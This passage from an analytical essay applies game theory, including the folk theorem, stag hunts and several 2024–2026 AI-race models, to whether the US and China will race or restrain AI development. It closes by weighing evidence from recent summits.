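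Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow also pointed to a model that does give definite forecasts. This was Bueno de Mesquita's computer program, which uses experts' data on the people and groups involved in a political dispute to predict how it will end. Stanley Feder of the Central Intelligence Agency reported that it was right about 90 percent of the time. According to Wilson Quarterly's *A New Science of Politics?*, Walt replied that readers should take such claims "with many grains of salt". Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't solve the problem the folk theorem raises. A program that always applies the same procedure to the data will return one answer, but a repeated game between the same actors could still have more than one equilibrium.

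### Models as a way to think

In *On the Proper Use of Game-Theoretic Models in Conflict Studies*, Slantchev (2017), who builds such models, regards them as tools for exploring ideas and telling clear stories. Slantchev rejects the premise, shared by Walt and most of the defenders, that models are meant to produce testable predictions. On Slantchev's view, multiple equilibria may not be a problem, because the real world may also allow several solutions.

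Slantchev illustrates this with a dispute about the causes of war. Many scholars believe that wars start when both sides are optimistic about winning. In 2007 Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay published a proof that rational states could not go to war for this reason. Slantchev could find no mistake in the mathematics but didn't believe the conclusion. Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar traced it to the assumptions that either state could prevent a war on its own by choosing to negotiate, and that the terms of peace did not depend on what the states did. Under those assumptions a state could impose a settlement that left its enemy worse off than fighting. Fey and Ramsay were not persuaded, but the exchange showed exactly what the two sides disagreed about.

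The folk theorem is valuable because someone who understands it will not take a long arms race as proof that both governments wanted one, or a long peace as proof that neither was tempted to break it. But Slantchev's view helps only those who don't need a forecast. A government deciding whether to restrain its AI program has to form some expectation about its rival, and it can't tell which outcome to prepare for just by learning that both make sense.

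### Ruling outcomes out and predicting change

A better defense of prediction is that a model with many equilibria can still exclude some outcomes. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow give an example from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The book compares world politics to a prisoner's dilemma in one place and in another to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has cooperative equilibria, but no two-player zero-sum game does. An analyst who knew which description was right would know whether cooperation was possible.

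Models may also predict how behavior changes with conditions, even if they can't predict the behavior itself. Economists call such predictions comparative statics. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow defend *War and Reason* (1992), which Bueno de Mesquita wrote with David Lalman, on similar grounds. They write that the book's hypotheses are about differences across many cases, so a single case is not the right test.

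Predicting the direction of change works well in some games. In the stag hunt, each state's restraint makes the other's more worthwhile. For games of this kind, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that a change that favors restraint can't reduce it in either the most or the least restrained equilibrium. States that stay in one of these two equilibria will therefore move in the predicted direction or not at all. But the theorem doesn't rule out their switching from one of these equilibria to the other.

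Suppose the states in the stag hunt build better defenses against AI-assisted attacks, so a state that shows restraint alone now gets a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both still equilibria, but restraint has become safer. Before the change, a state needed at least a 50 percent chance that its rival would restrain in order to choose restraint itself. Now 33 percent is enough. An analyst would naturally predict more restraint, or at least no less.

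But each state sees its rival building something large and secret, and can't be sure that it is only defensive. If each state had put the chance of the other's restraint at 60 percent, that was high enough for both to hold back. If the construction lowers that estimate to 30 percent, both now race. They do so even though the construction also made restraint more rewarding, because each now expects less restraint from the other.

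Comparing many cases solves the problem only if expectations don't change along with the payoffs. If many states are in this position, and their confidence in their rivals is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, half of them restrain at first. If better defenses leave their confidence alone, the share rises to 67 percent, and a statistical test will confirm the prediction. If the defenses also lower every state's confidence by 20 percentage points, the share falls to 47 percent. The test would then suggest that better defenses cause racing, which is true of their total effect, including the lost confidence, but the opposite of what the payoffs implied. In international politics, governments often read changes large enough to alter the payoffs as signs of each other's intentions.

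Predictions about change can also depend on details of the model. In a 1994 article, Fearon argued that only determined challengers threaten a visibly strong defender, so a strong defender's attempts to make them back down during a crisis should fail more often. Slantchev later built a model in which the defender also chooses how many troops to mobilize. Stronger defenders can mobilize more aggressively, and their attempts should then succeed more often. These competing predictions were hard to test with the available data. Slantchev found that a variable researchers had treated as the forces present at the scene of a crisis actually measured each country's overall strength, adjusted for distance.

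A prediction is much safer when the change is large enough to remove an equilibrium. If defenses were so good that a state got 1.1 from restraint even when its rival raced, restraint would be its best choice whatever the rival did, so suspicion would no longer matter and racing would stop being an equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a low enough discount factor also removes the restraint equilibrium, but no discount factor is high enough to remove permanent racing.

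Monitoring works similarly in Fearon's account of arms control. The model predicts that states won't bargain seriously over an agreement they can't check, but when satellites make checking possible, it predicts only that an agreement could hold if the states reach one. Repeated games therefore predict when restraint will break down more reliably than when it will begin.

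## What do models of an AI race predict, and where do they leave the outcome open?

Formal models of an AI race usually assume that a developer can go faster by taking less care. Most later work refers back to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

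A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The teams choose only once, and the model gives a definite level of danger. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, both choose full safety if neither knows either team's capability, so there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak reduces safety to compensate. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 42 percent, because the leader reduces safety whenever the other team is close behind. More competitors can also increase the danger. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk rises from 0 to 60 percent.

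Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which all teams follow the same rule, and they find one in each setting. Their model therefore predicts how danger changes with enmity, information and the number of teams. But it assumes that teams can't react to each other over time and that, when enmity is at its highest, no outcome is worse for a team than a rival's victory. Later models relax one or both of these assumptions, and some have more than one equilibrium.

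### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, September 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, moves forward at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. When either firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters arrive, stays the same or rises as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

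A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

The paper compares two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always develops at full speed. A pacing firm matches the speed of the safety threshold when both firms are level with it. If it is behind, it hurries to catch up, and if it is ahead, it decides whether and when to slow down for its rival. Which strategy is stable depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. The paper's example has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

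| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing does. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. When the hazard is lower than that, the extra growth is worth the danger even if both race. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down, it loses its own extra growth but still suffers from its rival's, so its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, or 1. Slowing down also avoids the hazard only until the rival catches up.

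At an effective hazard of 0.9, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Suppose the leader is on the threshold at 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. In multiples of the leader's initial rate of profit, racing all along is worth 0.3448 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing after it catches up, and about 0.370, by the model's formulas, if the rival paces instead. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will then pace too.

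Both equilibria are Markov perfect. Racing is the only Markov perfect equilibrium in the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here a firm that breaks away changes the capabilities, and Markov strategies can respond to that change.

The middle region, where payoffs don't determine the outcome, is (1 − g)β wide. It covers a wider range of hazards when each firm is harmed more by its rival's progress.

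Faster safety research can settle the outcome. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 once the firms cross the threshold, pacing is unstable when g is below 0.1, both strategies are stable when g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and racing is unstable when g is above 0.55. In the example, making safety research slightly more than 10 percent faster would remove the racing equilibrium. This result depends on the danger appearing as soon as the firms cross the threshold. If the danger builds slowly from zero, racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms.

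The outcome also depends on where the firms start. With the same constant hazard and g = 1/2, firms that are level with each other but already above the threshold will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes less than about 0.12 units of time. If it takes longer, they race even in the pacing equilibrium.

### When firms can react to the past

Markov strategies rule out many threats, so the paper also considers all subgame-perfect equilibria. Some of the predictions still hold, although the folk theorem might lead one to expect that almost anything is possible. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level on the threshold race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is because each firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff, and under these conditions no other path gives the two firms as large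 a total payoff. With α = 2 and β = 1, the discount rate plus the effective hazard must be more than 5. The example's discount rate is 3, so the result doesn't cover it.

If safety moves at more than half the firms' top speed and the discount rate is above α, the paper also gives an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, which holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. This limit relies on a firm being able to stop and let its rival set the pace. The rival would also lose everything in a disaster, so it has its own reason to be careful.

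In the middle region, more outcomes are possible when firms can react to past behavior. For some payoffs, firms that don't discount the future too heavily can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. States can also take turns racing alone in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here taking turns can be better for both sides than steady restraint.

Pacing also depends on how soon a firm finds out that its rival has sped up. In one version of the model, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag, until the firm deploys the system. A firm that races in secret builds a lead during the lag and keeps it even if its rival then races too. Firms can sustain pacing despite a longer lag when the technology is more dangerous. With a constant hazard of 0.6, the lag can be at most about 0.09 units of time. With a hazard of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.61, and above 1 there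 is no limit. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag.

When two firms start level, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to race, whatever the lag and however high the hazard. A firm that slows down alone gives up profit without reducing the danger, because its rival still advances the frontier.

### How far a race goes

In an earlier model, two firms choose only when to stop developing a technology, and they can't restart. Risk comes from developing the technology rather than from having it, so the risk ends when both have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) shows that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium the leading firm goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never started, and no further than a firm that keeps wrongly believing its rival is about to stop.

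In one example, two firms compete for shares of a growing prize while the hazard rises from 0.2. With one set of numbers, the more advanced firm stops after between 1.9 and 3.5 units of time, which implies a 44 to 78 percent chance of disaster. The range is wide, but it rules out both early restraint and an endless race, and every stopping time within it carries a serious risk.

The limits depend on fast news and on trust. If news that a firm has stopped travels slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium alongside stopping. Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival is of a type that never stops, whatever happens. In their main numerical example, racing forever is worth only about an eighth as much as stopping together at once. If news takes two units of time on average, the outcome depends as follows on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

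| Chance that the rival is rational | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | Stopping at once is stable, and endless racing by two rational firms is unlikely |

At even odds, for example, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4.4 percent in any equilibrium.

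Faster news that a rival has stopped can make the outcome worse before it makes it better. Suppose each firm sees an 8.3 percent chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time, stopping together is one of the equilibria. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. If it takes less than 0.56 units, a firm can stop first without losing too much.

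The upper limit on the race depends on stops being permanent, but governments can restart a program they have halted. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms can resume, the threat of doing so could sustain either a longer race or an earlier stop. This brings back the folk theorem's problem of multiple equilibria.

Both papers model firms that maximize profit, and each suggests only in a footnote that its results might apply to the United States and China. In these models, a firm loses its future profits in a disaster, while a government would also lose citizens and perhaps the country. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if the players took such losses into account. But a government that fears domination may also suffer more than a company from a rival's progress. In the model, this greater harm raises β, which widens the region where racing and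 pacing are both stable.

### Four worlds for two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a game between two states. Each chooses once between racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, and pausing for maximum safety. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins by racing, there is a 15 percent chance that humans lose control. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if the other state wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If humans lose control, both states lose C, which can be much more than 1.

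When the states are equally capable, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, at the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty. Whether that is worth the risk depends on C. The paper sorts the possibilities into four worlds:

| World | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race |
| Subversion | The stronger state pauses and the weaker one races |
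| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

Payoffs leave the outcome open only in the Trust world. Roussel and colleagues explain that the Trust and Subversion worlds appear because their model lets a catastrophe be worse than losing to a rival and gives states a choice between two policies instead of a continuous range of safety levels. *Racing to the Precipice* makes neither assumption.

The 15 percent figure is a judgment. It rests on surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at about 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad. The paper's formulas show how much the assumption matters for equally capable states:

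| Risk if a racer wins | Winner's advantage W | Technological uncertainty | Both outcomes stable when C is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 15% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 and 2.2 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 and 5.9 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.1 | 2.9 and 5.2 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 and 21 |

The range is widest in the last row partly because the model assumes that a state that takes more risk also gains more speed.

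The outcome is easier to predict when one state is clearly ahead. Under the assumptions in the first row, the Trust world disappears once the stronger state would win more than about 79 percent of contests in which both made the same choice. If it would win 88 percent, for example, both states race when C is below 1.4 and both pause when C is above 3.6. Between those values, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races. Each value of C therefore has only one stable outcome, except at the two boundaries.

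Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite public warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. But if two equal states began in the Preemption world, rising fear would move them into the Trust world before Safe Harmony, and in the Trust world they might either pause or keep racing.

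The model is a game played only once. If states could respond to each other over several rounds, a pause might be stable even in the Preemption world.

### Is racing always the better choice?

Writers who expect a race often argue that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes this argument and disputes it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes it. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. More safety means slower growth in capability, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure, and both states cut safety to the minimum. The paper assumes that the danger of falling behind is immediate while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future, so it leaves catastrophe out of the formula for security, which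 makes racing the better choice by assumption.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the same fear and reach the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The system would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and even if they kept control, the few people in charge could threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would prefer restraint to racing if it expected its rival to hold back. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

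In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing is worth 1, and a lone racer gets 2 while its rival gets 0. Restraint is the better choice if a state thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is more than one in nine. They infer that verification need not be perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race.

That inference depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for a state at an adversary's mercy, which they also describe as the worst possible position. If that position is worth −50 instead, the game is still a trust dilemma with the same two equilibria, but each state needs to be 86 percent sure that its rival will show restraint before doing the same. Someone could accept their view that restraint is stable and still expect a race.

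*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between normal development and a faster approach with less attention to risk. Which game they are playing depends on the payoffs. If the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived cost of haste, both have a reason to accelerate. If the cost is larger, cooperation becomes more stable, but they may still accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

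Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. In Tan's model, the first state to deploy very powerful AI pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the state gains its full value V. Otherwise a disaster costs both states D. If the other state gets no share of the value, the payoffs are

- for the state that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
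- for the state that doesn't: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. If I is 1, π is 0.5, V is 6 and D is 10, deploying first is worth −3 and being second is worth −5, so a state deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range in which this happens the "suicide region".

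The comparison assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys. Tan acknowledges this, describing the model as one of a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. But suppose that both states could wait and each get a payoff of 0, and that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first and only the first incurs the cost.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
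| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −5, −3 |
| **A deploys** | −3, −5 | −4, −4 |

This is a stag hunt, so mutual waiting and mutual deployment are both stable. At these payoffs, a state should wait if it sees at least a 25 percent chance that its rival will wait. A larger disaster lowers this threshold, to 2 percent if D is 100 instead of 10.

Tan's cancellation is therefore correct for a state that is certain its rival will go ahead. Tan also considers a state that believes it would handle the technology more safely than its rival. A larger potential disaster gives this state more reason to deploy first, because it expects its rival to cause one. This argument also applies only if the state expects its rival to deploy when the state itself holds back.

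### Sabotage as punishment

In all these models, a state can punish a racer only by racing too. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher threat, mutual assured AI malfunction, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that tried to build superintelligence could expect its rivals to disrupt the project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes the plan as allowing covert sabotage or cyberattacks, with physical attacks as a last resort.

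In the running example's prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger threatens a permanent race, worth 1 a year to each state. Suppose the punishment is instead lasting mutual sabotage, worth −2 a year to both. Restraint is then stable if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) − 2δ,

so the discount factor must be at least 2/7, or about 0.29, instead of 0.5. States could also tolerate slower detection. At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint survives a delay of up to 11 rounds before the punishment starts, compared with 6 under the threat of racing.

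If a state under attack would do better by not striking back, the threat of permanent mutual sabotage isn't credible. A short punishment that restarts whenever a state fails to carry it out can solve this, as in the embargo game. One year of mutual sabotage deters racing at a discount factor of 0.4 or more. If a state could get −1 rather than −2 by shirking, states would still carry out the punishment, because a shirker would gain 1 now and lose 5 the following year.

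A harsher punishment also makes more unequal arrangements stable. Suppose A races every year while B always restrains, so A gets 5 a year and B gets 0. If the punishment for racing were a permanent race, B would never accept this, because it could get 1 a year by racing. If the punishment were sabotage, racing would bring B 1 this year and −2 in every later year. B would then accept permanent inferiority if its discount factor were at least one third, so the same threat that keeps two equal states restrained can also protect one state's monopoly.

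Sabotage could also deter racing without any long-run threat. Suppose it could stop a lone racer within the same round, leaving it with a payoff of −2 instead of 5. If the chance of success were at least 29 percent, a state whose rival held back would no longer gain by racing. This would turn the single-round prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, provided that the other state was willing to carry out the attack.

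According to *Against racing to AGI*, supporters of mutual sabotage think it costs much less and is less likely to fail than other ways of dealing with the threat, including a massive investment in racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became well protected against hacking and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites other critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work.

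A state might also attack because it fears what its rival would do after winning. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage tries to signal that it wouldn't use that advantage against the other state's sovereignty. If the signal fails, the other state may start a preventive conflict. The states could end up in a conflict that both want to avoid because one can't tell what the other intends.

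### Payoffs or expectations

Several of these disagreements are about payoffs. Katzke and Futerman disagree with *Some Simple Economics of AGI* about whether a state would do better by racing alone than under mutual restraint. Disputes about how fast safety research moves, or how likely sabotage is to succeed, are also about the numbers in a model. Evidence about the technology could in principle settle these disputes, and if it showed that the payoffs fall outside the range that produces two equilibria, it would also settle which outcome the model predicts.

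Tan and Katzke and Futerman disagree mainly about which equilibrium to expect. Both sides accept that a catastrophe would be shared and that a state should race if its rival is determined to. Tan takes the rival's racing as given, while Katzke and Futerman think that states can come to expect restraint from each other. A better estimate of the danger wouldn't settle the disagreement, because racing and restraint can both be stable at the same level of danger.

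The danger still affects how much trust restraint requires. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with equally capable states and the assumptions in the first row of their ranges above, pausing and racing are both stable at each of these costs:

| Cost of losing control, C | Confidence in the rival's pause needed to pause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 2.9 | 50% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 8 | 3% |

Both pausing and racing are equilibria in every row, so finding the equilibria doesn't show how the rows differ. If C is 8, only extreme distrust would keep two governments racing, but if C is 2, ordinary suspicion is enough.

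## What evidence could show which equilibrium the AI powers are in?

Two governments can behave the same way for years under very different equilibria, because the equilibria may differ only in off-path behavior, meaning what each government would do if the other changed course. Nobody sees whether either would retaliate against racing while both hold back, or whether either would match a pause while both race.

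Suppose A is racing and wants to know whether B would pause if A did. B may be a conditional restrainer, which races only because it expects A to race, or it may be determined to race whatever A does. Both kinds of rival race as long as A does, so if A starts out thinking them equally likely, ten years of watching B race should not change that estimate.

### What a pause could reveal

A learns more if it pauses and watches what B does next. Suppose a conditional restrainer has a 60 percent chance of slowing down soon after A's pause, and a rival that will race regardless has a 10 percent chance. A slowdown is six times as likely if B is a conditional restrainer. If A started with even odds, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, raises them to six to one after a slowdown, or an 86 percent chance that B is a conditional restrainer. These probabilities are invented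 for illustration.

| What A observes | Probability if B restrains conditionally | Probability if B races regardless | A's belief in conditional restraint, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| B slows soon after A's pause | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| B does not slow after A's pause | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% |
| B goes a quarter without a major release | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56% |

A quarter without a major release is weak evidence, because companies working at full speed may still go three months without one. To learn as much as it would from one prompt slowdown, A would need about eight such quarters, and they would have to be independent of each other. They might not be, since one chip shortage could explain all eight.

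The difference can determine whether A should show restraint. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.55, A needs 69 percent confidence in the rival to justify restraint. The slowdown raises A's confidence above that level, but the quiet quarter doesn't.

A government that starts from deep distrust will still have doubts after a good result. If A's confidence starts at 10 percent, B's slowdown raises it only to 40 percent. Something else may also slow B at the same time. If A tightened its export controls on chips in the month it paused, even a B that intended to race might have to slow down. If the controls raised such a B's chance of slowing from 10 to 40 percent, a slowdown would raise A's confidence from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

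At a discount factor of 0.9, pausing for a year while B races also lowers A's payoff by 1, but lasting mutual restraint from the next year on would raise it by 18. The pause is therefore worthwhile if A sees at least a 6 percent chance that B will respond by pausing permanently. But suppose a year of racing alone gives B a one-in-four chance of a permanent lead, which would leave A with nothing from then on. The pause is then worthwhile only if A sees at least a 24 percent chance that B will do so. Governments that are most afraid of falling behind are therefore the least likely to find out whether their rival would stop too.

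Even when a rival does something unexpected, observers may learn too little from it. Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026) note in *Off-Path Beliefs* that situations nobody expects to reach are, by definition, hard to observe directly, so they created such situations in a simple experiment. Participants chose one of two pairs of sums of money, then took one sum from that pair. Choosing the pair with the smaller top prize was a clear mistake, which participants made 5.7 percent of the time. After that mistake, they were over 10 percentage points more likely to also take the smaller sum from the pair.

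A separate group earned money for predicting these choices. They expected some connection between the two mistakes but used only about a ninth of the information in the first one. More than one in eight always said the first mistake had no chance of happening. When asked to suppose that it had happened, these people still didn't expect a second mistake to be more likely than usual.

If A updated as little on B's slowdown (measured in log odds), its confidence would rise from 50 percent to about 55 percent, not 86. Guessing whether strangers made mistakes with small sums at stake isn't much like judging a rival government, so the effect may differ in size between governments. But officials who are certain that a rival would never pause could easily dismiss a real pause as an accident or a trick.

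### Evidence about what a state would do

Governments rarely pause just to see how a rival will react, so analysts have to look for cases where a state changed course for other reasons and its rival responded. Late in 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty. For almost three years nobody could be sure how Washington would respond if Moscow resumed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed about two weeks later. The threat of retaliation had been real, although some American officials had wanted to resume testing anyway.

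A state's response to a rival is less informative if the state had other reasons to act that way. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Gorbachev may have been responding to American restraint, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and he needed to bring scattered weapons under control whatever the Americans did.

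A state can also reveal its intentions by taking a step that would not be worthwhile for a state with other intentions. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) uses this idea to explain how rivals reassure each other. In the running example, suppose B's discount factor is either 0.9, in which case it would keep to mutual restraint, or 0.4, in which case it would race as soon as A held back. If a step by B this year would persuade A to hold back from next year on, that is worth 18 to the patient B but only 1.6 to the impatient B, which gains from just one year of racing alone. A one-year pause sets B back by 1, so either B would make it and A would learn nothing. A step that set B back by 2 would be worthwhile only for the patient B.

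Steps that a government can undo next week usually fail this test because the government gives up too little by taking them. But if a state withdraws a concession when its rival gives nothing back, it shows that its restraint depends on the rival's, which a permanent concession can't show.

Internal plans and budgets are the closest thing to direct evidence about off-path behavior, because they describe what a government would do in situations that haven't occurred. When the Senate considered the 1963 test ban, the Kennedy administration promised to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union broke it. Staying ready required money and facilities, which made the threat more believable. A reserve of chips kept in case a rival broke an AI agreement would be similar evidence. But armed forces also plan for many things their governments would never do.

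Inspectors can establish what a state is doing, which is most useful when the state thought nobody could see, but they may not be able to establish why. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, and secretly expanded its own program. Inspectors might have exposed this. But Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program, later said he had believed the Americans were doing the same. Inspecting Soviet laboratories could not have shown whether the Soviet Union would have stopped if it had known that the American program was over.

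Knowing a leader's domestic constraints helps distinguish restraint the leader chose from restraint others imposed. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992 because Congress required it over President Bush's objections, so the halt was poor evidence of Bush's intentions. But it was probably better evidence of later American behavior than a promise from Bush would have been, because a president cannot repeal a law alone.

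Finally, leaders' beliefs about a rival matter most in a stag hunt. Ronald Reagan wrote in a memoir that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. An analyst who knew only that Moscow was arming could not have told whether it was acting from fear or ambition. Private statements are stronger evidence of what leaders believe than public ones, which leaders also use to bargain and to impress voters.

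### The American and Chinese record

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had announced a pause in AI development to see how the other would respond. Analysts have to rely on talks, trade measures and accusations, most of which would be about equally likely whether or not the two states were willing to hold back.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022. Neither government has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, whatever its rival does, so the statement fits a racing equilibrium and a restrained one equally well.

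Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The talks produced no signed agreement, and American chips licensed for sale to China were still not shipping four months later, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Xi called for "constructive strategic stability", which CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets as an attempt to extend the trade truce, head off new export controls and gain time. China would want time whether it planned to catch up or to negotiate limits, so we can't tell from its friendly language which it plans to do.

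Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed that summer that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. This is some evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, though their views may differ from what state media publish. If they do agree, they might see an American pause as a sign of weakness, which would give them less reason to pause in return.

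At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for the technology. The close match is some progress since the May summit. After that summit, the White House announced shared positions on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

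The matching texts are good evidence that both sides agreed to the same thing, but the agreement requires little of them and doesn't limit development. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the governments would have to tell each other. Two states that fully intend to race could still want such a channel, because an accident might otherwise start a conflict that neither wants. Washington and Moscow, for example, kept building missiles after they set up their hotline in 1963.

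The channel could provide better evidence once the governments use it. If one government reported an incident that the other would never have discovered, it would be giving up a secret to make the arrangement work. A government that meant to race regardless would be less likely to do that.

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the summit Xi publicly urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Xi may really want restraint, but a country that is behind also gains from slowing the one ahead. Trump's resistance may have been partly for show, since *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries were discussing guardrails in private while he rejected them in public.

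Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In December, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that China, in its own account, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

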